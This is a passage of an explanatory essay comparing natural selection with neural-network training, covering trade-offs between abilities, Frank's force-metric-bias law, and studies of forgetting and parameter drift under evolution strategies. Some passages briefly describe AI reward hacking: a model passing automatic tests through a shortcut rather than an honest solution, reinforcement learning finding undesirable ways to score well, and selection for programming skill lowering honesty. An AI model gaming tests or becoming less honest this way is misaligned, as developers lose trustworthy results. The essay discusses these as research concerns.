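For example, let *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Each has length 1, and their dot product is −0.8. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the parameters change by η × (0.6, 0.3), so the first score rises by 0.6η and the second falls by 0.3η, as in the animals. A favoured ability can therefore get worse even when the slopes are calculated exactly. As with forgetting, a small step can improve both scores unless the gradients are exactly opposed.

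A developer who notices the second score falling can change the weights on the two abilities. With weights of about 3.9 and 3.6, the same network gains η on the first ability and 0.5η on the second. This requires a parameter change about three and a half times as long, and the approximation becomes less accurate over longer steps, so the developer may have to split the change into several smaller ones. Wild animals have no equivalent remedy, because predators, weather and rivals determine the weights.

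*G* depends on the variants that a population carries, so selection cannot change a trait that has no heritable variation. *K* depends on the network's architecture and current parameters. Gradient training can change a parameter even if no other copy of the network has a different value for it.

### One law for both processes

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection and most training algorithms into a single equation:

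Δθ = M*f* + *b* + ξ

In this equation, θ is the traits or parameters. The force *f* is usually the slope of performance. The metric M scales movement by different amounts in different directions. The bias *b* covers changes that do not come directly from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps. The last term, ξ, is random noise that averages zero.

| Process | Metric M | Other terms |
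|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The covariances among traits in the population | Changes in traits during inheritance; chance |
| Plain gradient training | One step size for every parameter | Noise from using a sample of the data |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature | None in its basic form |
| Adam, a widely used training algorithm | A separate step size for each parameter | Momentum |

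Frank derives the law from the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts. One comes from some types becoming more common, and the other from changes within the types. The first part equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is the trait's variance times the slope of fitness against the trait.

Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and leaves 0.8 times the average number of offspring, while the other half has a value of 3 and leaves 1.2 times the average. If offspring resemble their parents, the mean rises from 2 to 2.2. Relative fitness rises by 0.4 as the trait value rises by 2, a slope of 0.2. Multiplying this slope by the variance, which is 1, gives the same change of 0.2 in the mean.

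The law undermines one version of the objection, since natural selection also moves a population along a slope. It does not show that animals and networks have similar trade-offs. Frank states that the law "is not an empirical hypothesis", and it would fit a process with severe trade-offs as well as one with none. The law is useful here for locating the differences between selection and training. Two processes with the same force can behave very differently if one has much more noise or a metric that blocks some directions.

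### What a developer can change

Developers choose a model's training objectives and how much weight each one gets. If the model loses an ability, they can add a term to the loss function that tests for it. They can also change the training data so that two behaviours don't always occur together, or add a part that takes over one of the competing tasks. Evolution can also produce new parts, such as the monitor lizard's throat pump, but developers can deliberately add one to the next version.

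AI developers can also go through intermediate designs that don't work. Every ancestor of a living lizard had to survive long enough to breed, but a half-trained network can fail every test and waste only computation. Developers can discard it, return to an earlier copy or start again with a different architecture.

This freedom comes more from the developer than from gradient descent. A single training run moves in small steps that mostly reduce the loss, so it can get stuck at a point where every small change raises the loss, much as a population can get stuck where every small change lowers fitness. The developer usually has to change the run to get it out, for example by adding parameters or training on something else for a while.

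### When a designer can beat an evolved compromise

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) is about medical enhancement of people, but its argument applies to any attempt to improve a highly optimised system. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If the change is as good as it looks, there should be a reason evolution has not already made it.

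An evolved compromise may no longer be the best one if conditions have changed. The human brain, for example, makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, the benefits of a more active brain might not have justified the extra energy, but many people today could easily eat the extra calories.

People may also want traits that evolution did not favour. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. A more compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later returned to attack, and so left fewer children. Greater compassion could still be good for society. The drug would reduce reproductive success, but most people would accept that.

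Alternatively, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton, for example. Losing the appendix would probably have increased our ancestors' chances of survival, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one. A surgeon can remove the organ in one operation, whereas evolution would have had to shrink it gradually, through a series of worse designs.

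Inheritance can also prevent a good combination of genes from spreading to everyone. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. When both parents have one copy, a quarter of their children on average inherit two, so selection cannot give everyone exactly one. Time also limits selection. A mutation that increases fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

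If none of these explanations fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a drawback that nobody has noticed. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of their work, uses drugs that reduce the need for sleep as an example. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could manage with less sleep. But sleep has other important functions that biologists don't understand well, so staying awake longer may have drawbacks besides using more calories.

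When a change seems to make a model safer without any drawback, developers can likewise ask why training had not already produced it. Often the reason is that the training loss did not measure that kind of safety, just as a drug might increase compassion because natural selection did not favor as much of it as people value. An easy change is more suspicious when it appears to improve the same score that months of training had already raised as far as they could. Developers should then look for damage elsewhere or an error in the test.

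There is less reason to assume that an existing compromise is a good one in a network than in a body. Natural selection has tested human bodies as wholes for hundreds of thousands of years, while a network's training lasts weeks or months and tests only what the training objective measures. Large avoidable losses should therefore be less surprising in a network than in an animal, and the experiments on safety training found them.

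### What direct optimisation leaves out

Gradient training has the advantage of optimising directly, but only for the quantity in the loss, which is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. A developer may want a model that solves programming tasks honestly but reward it for passing automatic tests. If a shortcut also passes the tests, the gradient points towards it as readily as towards an honest solution, and a better optimiser would reach the wrong result sooner.

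Training does not protect abilities that the loss leaves out. Such an ability has a weight of zero in the equation for a gradient step, but the step can still change its score. If the weights are (1, 0) and the dot product of the two abilities' gradients is −0.8, every gain of 1 in the trained ability lowers the other by 0.8.

Natural selection protects some abilities better than narrow fine-tuning does. A lizard in the wild has to find food, escape predators, resist disease and mate with the same body, so a mutation that damages any of these abilities tends to reduce its number of offspring. Selection therefore tends to preserve them without anyone having to list them in advance. Abilities that the environment does not test can decay. Lenski's bacteria, for example, became less able to use other nutrients after many generations in flasks of glucose. Narrow fine-tuning is more like those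 flasks than like the wild, because it tests only a few abilities.

Developers also use selection. They train several versions of a model, keep the best and reuse its data, methods or parameters to build the next one. Suppose a team fine-tunes ten copies with different random seeds and releases the one that scores highest on programming. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If programming and honesty had a correlation of −0.8 across the copies, the chosen copy would be about 1.2 standard deviations below average in honesty, even though no gradient had pushed it toward dishonesty.

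The team could avoid most of this loss by also measuring honesty and giving it some weight when choosing a copy. As with the deer, this works only if the copies vary. If all ten are equally dishonest, choosing among them cannot help, but further training might.

### Closer to breeding than to evolution

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because breeders choose which traits to favour and control the conditions in which their animals or plants live. The wild radish breeders, for example, separated two lengths with a genetic correlation of 0.85, although by Lande's equation separating them is about twelve times slower than increasing both, if the two lengths vary equally.

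Selective breeding is coarser than gradient training because breeders have to wait for useful variants and must accept or reject a whole animal with all its genes, while gradient training calculates a separate change for each parameter. But breeders and developers can both neglect side effects. Breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces produced many dogs that struggle to breathe, a harm that could arise without any breeder intending it.

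Some writers reject comparisons with evolution altogether. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) responds to a prediction that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, as human capabilities did when culture began to develop. He argues that the human jump happened because people became able to teach their children. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, but before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died, and only small genetic changes passed to the next generation. With teaching, passing on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned was enough for culture to advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

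AI training has no such waste for a new process to recover, because developers put most of their computation into training the model itself and keep the result. Pope concludes that an evolutionary event is no evidence about AI if AI development lacks the mechanism that caused it. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can't learn about the risks of their own cars from those explosions.

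Pope's test works well for trade-offs, although he was not writing about them. It rules out arguments such as "evolution could not combine these two abilities, so training cannot either". Evolution may have failed to combine them because an intermediate form was unfit or because there was too little time, and a developer need not face either obstacle. An argument from the iguana passes the test if somebody can show that a network meets the four conditions from the lizard case. The evidence then comes from the network, and the iguana is useful only as a guide to what to look for.

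Pope's account also implies that evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then learns, while gradient training changes the network's connections directly. Training is therefore closer to the learning that happens in one animal's lifetime. This makes Lande's equation an imperfect guide to a training run, because the equation describes a population of separate individuals and a run usually has only one network.

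### Training a language model by random variation

One training method does use a population. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a network, score each copy, and move the original towards the alterations that scored well. In the version described by Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, each round has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the model and add different random noise to all the parameters of each.
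2. Give every copy the same tasks and record its score.
3. Convert each score to *Z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the copies.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its *Z*, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original parameters.

The copies are then discarded, and the next round starts from the updated model. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies, even for models with billions of parameters. Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks.

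One test of evolution strategies against gradient-based reinforcement learning used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best version of GRPO raised it to 32.5%. GRPO is a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

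Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers. Without an added penalty, reinforcement learning, the more direct method, tended to find undesirable ways to score well, but evolution strategies did not. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies favour a trick only if it works across many slightly altered copies of the model.

### Forgetting that continues after the gain has stopped

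In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues studied how evolution strategies affect abilities a model already has (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*). They trained two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, using 200 examples from each set. Evolution strategies beat GRPO or came within about 4 points of it in seven of the eight comparisons, and trailed it by 22 points in the eighth. This result is much less favourable to evolution strategies than the one Qiu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two teams set up GRPO differently.

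Abdi and colleagues then tracked an ability the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had, choosing sensible continuations of a text, while the model learned Countdown. This ability stayed stable with GRPO. With evolution strategies, it kept declining even after Countdown performance came close to its maximum at about 200 rounds, and it ended about 10% below its best level.

The timing suggests that most of this loss was the decay of an ability that nothing maintained, rather than a trade-off. If the new skill had displaced the old one, the decline should have slowed when the new skill stopped improving, but it continued.

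After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the model's parameters about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. GRPO had left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged, while evolution strategies had changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes, but their evidence is an association in a single model, trained on one new task and tested on one old one.

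### Why the parameters drift

A small example shows how evolution strategies can change parameters that have no effect on the score. Suppose a network has two parameters, only the first of which matters, and we make two copies. The noise is (1, 0.5) in the first copy and (−1, 0.1) in the second. The first copy scores better, so its *Z* is 1 and the other's is −1. The weighted average of the noise is

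[(1, 0.5) − (−1, 0.1)] ÷ 2 = (1, 0.2)

The first parameter moves in a useful direction. The second also moves, but only because the better copy happened to have more noise there. Gradient training would not have changed the second parameter, since its slope is zero. In the next round it will move at random again, with no tendency to return to its earlier value.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, published an analysis of this random walk in April 2026. When the score depends on very few of the possible directions of change, they derive an expected squared distance from the starting point of about

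α²*Td* / *N*

where α is the step size, *T* the number of rounds, *d* the number of parameters and *N* the number of copies. In their experiments α was 0.00075, *N* was 30 and the model had about 4 billion parameters. After 100 rounds, the formula gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3. After 400 rounds the distance should be twice as large, or about 173, and they measured 173.0. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8.

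Nearly all of the movement was therefore random, and most of it was harmless. The models trained by the two methods reached similar accuracy, and models partway between them performed about as well. But a large enough random displacement damages general abilities. After training on four tasks in a row, the evolution-strategies model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution-strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

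When Hoy and colleagues gave each task 300 rounds instead of 100, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply. Performance on the new tasks improved slightly more in the longer runs, so part of the extra damage could come from a conflict between tasks. But the random walk would also cause more damage in longer runs, even if the tasks did not compete.

Genetic drift is a similar process in biology, in which variants with little effect on fitness become common or disappear by chance. Drift is weaker in larger populations, just as the random walk is weaker with more copies. Frank's law includes both in the noise term ξ.

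### Large drift without broad forgetting

Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that large drift need not cause much forgetting (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, August 2026). They trained four models on mathematics with each of two methods, evolution strategies and GRPO, using the same amount of computation. Evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for three of the models on five tests they had not trained for: common sense, answering questions from several sources, Countdown, advanced science and programming.

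| Model | One answer: evolution strategies | One answer: GRPO | At least one correct in 32: evolution strategies | At least one correct in 32: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Neither GRPO nor evolution strategies caused broad forgetting. GRPO helped more when the model had one attempt, and evolution strategies helped more when it had 32. This is probably because GRPO concentrates a model's answers on solutions that have already worked, which makes the model more reliable but less likely to find unusual solutions. When Ba and colleagues trained a model with one method and then the other, they got combinations of the two scores that neither method reached alone, so the loss of variety under GRPO is at least partly avoidable.

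Resetting most of the smaller parameter changes to their original values left performance on the trained task broadly stable. The distance a model's parameters have moved is therefore a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed.

Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible because they trained for one or two passes through thousands of problems, while Hoy and colleagues used the same 200 prompts in all 100 rounds of a task. But the studies also differ in their models and tests, and nobody has yet varied only the size of the training set and shown that the forgetting disappears. Ba and colleagues also warn that evolution strategies may preserve some abilities less reliably when a model has to learn one task after another.

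*Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues, 2026) reports severe forgetting in that situation. The researchers trained one small network to control three simulated robots in turn, a hopper, a swimmer and a two-legged walker, for 1,000 rounds each. The network learned each new robot but lost much of its skill with the earlier ones. Scoring some copies on the earlier robots during later training greatly reduced the forgetting, but doing this too often made the network learn new robots less well. In terms of Lande's equation, this scoring gave the old skills a positive weight, and too much weight on them left less selection for the new one.

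### How far evolution strategies resemble natural selection

Evolution strategies use random variation and scoring, as natural selection does, but they have no lasting population. Each round adds random noise to copies of one model, then updates the model using an average of the noise from all the copies, subtracting the noise from those that scored badly. No copy has descendants of its own. In animals, separate families can keep different solutions for many generations, and mating can combine their genes.

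The variation also differs. In the studies above, evolution strategies add fresh noise to every parameter in each round. The noise is equal in size and independent across parameters, and this pattern stays the same throughout training. In a natural population, past selection, mutation and mating determine which traits vary and which vary together, so the correlations in G can change as the population evolves.

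With enough copies, the average update approaches the gradient of the score averaged over nearby parameter values. The experiments therefore compare a noisy gradient estimate with a more precise one. They also start from models already produced by gradient training, and a copy only has to survive a test that the researchers chose.

These experiments partly test the objection that training escapes trade-offs because it is direct. They suggest that a precise gradient avoids much of the random change that can degrade unused abilities. They do not show that it resolves conflicts between abilities, since nobody measured whether the tasks made incompatible demands on the networks. For a fairer comparison, researchers could evolve many separate lines of networks for hundreds of generations, let successful networks combine their parameters, and train matched networks by gradient on the same mixture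 of tasks. If both groups stopped at the same combinations of scores, the limit would probably lie in the networks or the tasks; if only one group stopped there, the search process would be the more likely cause.
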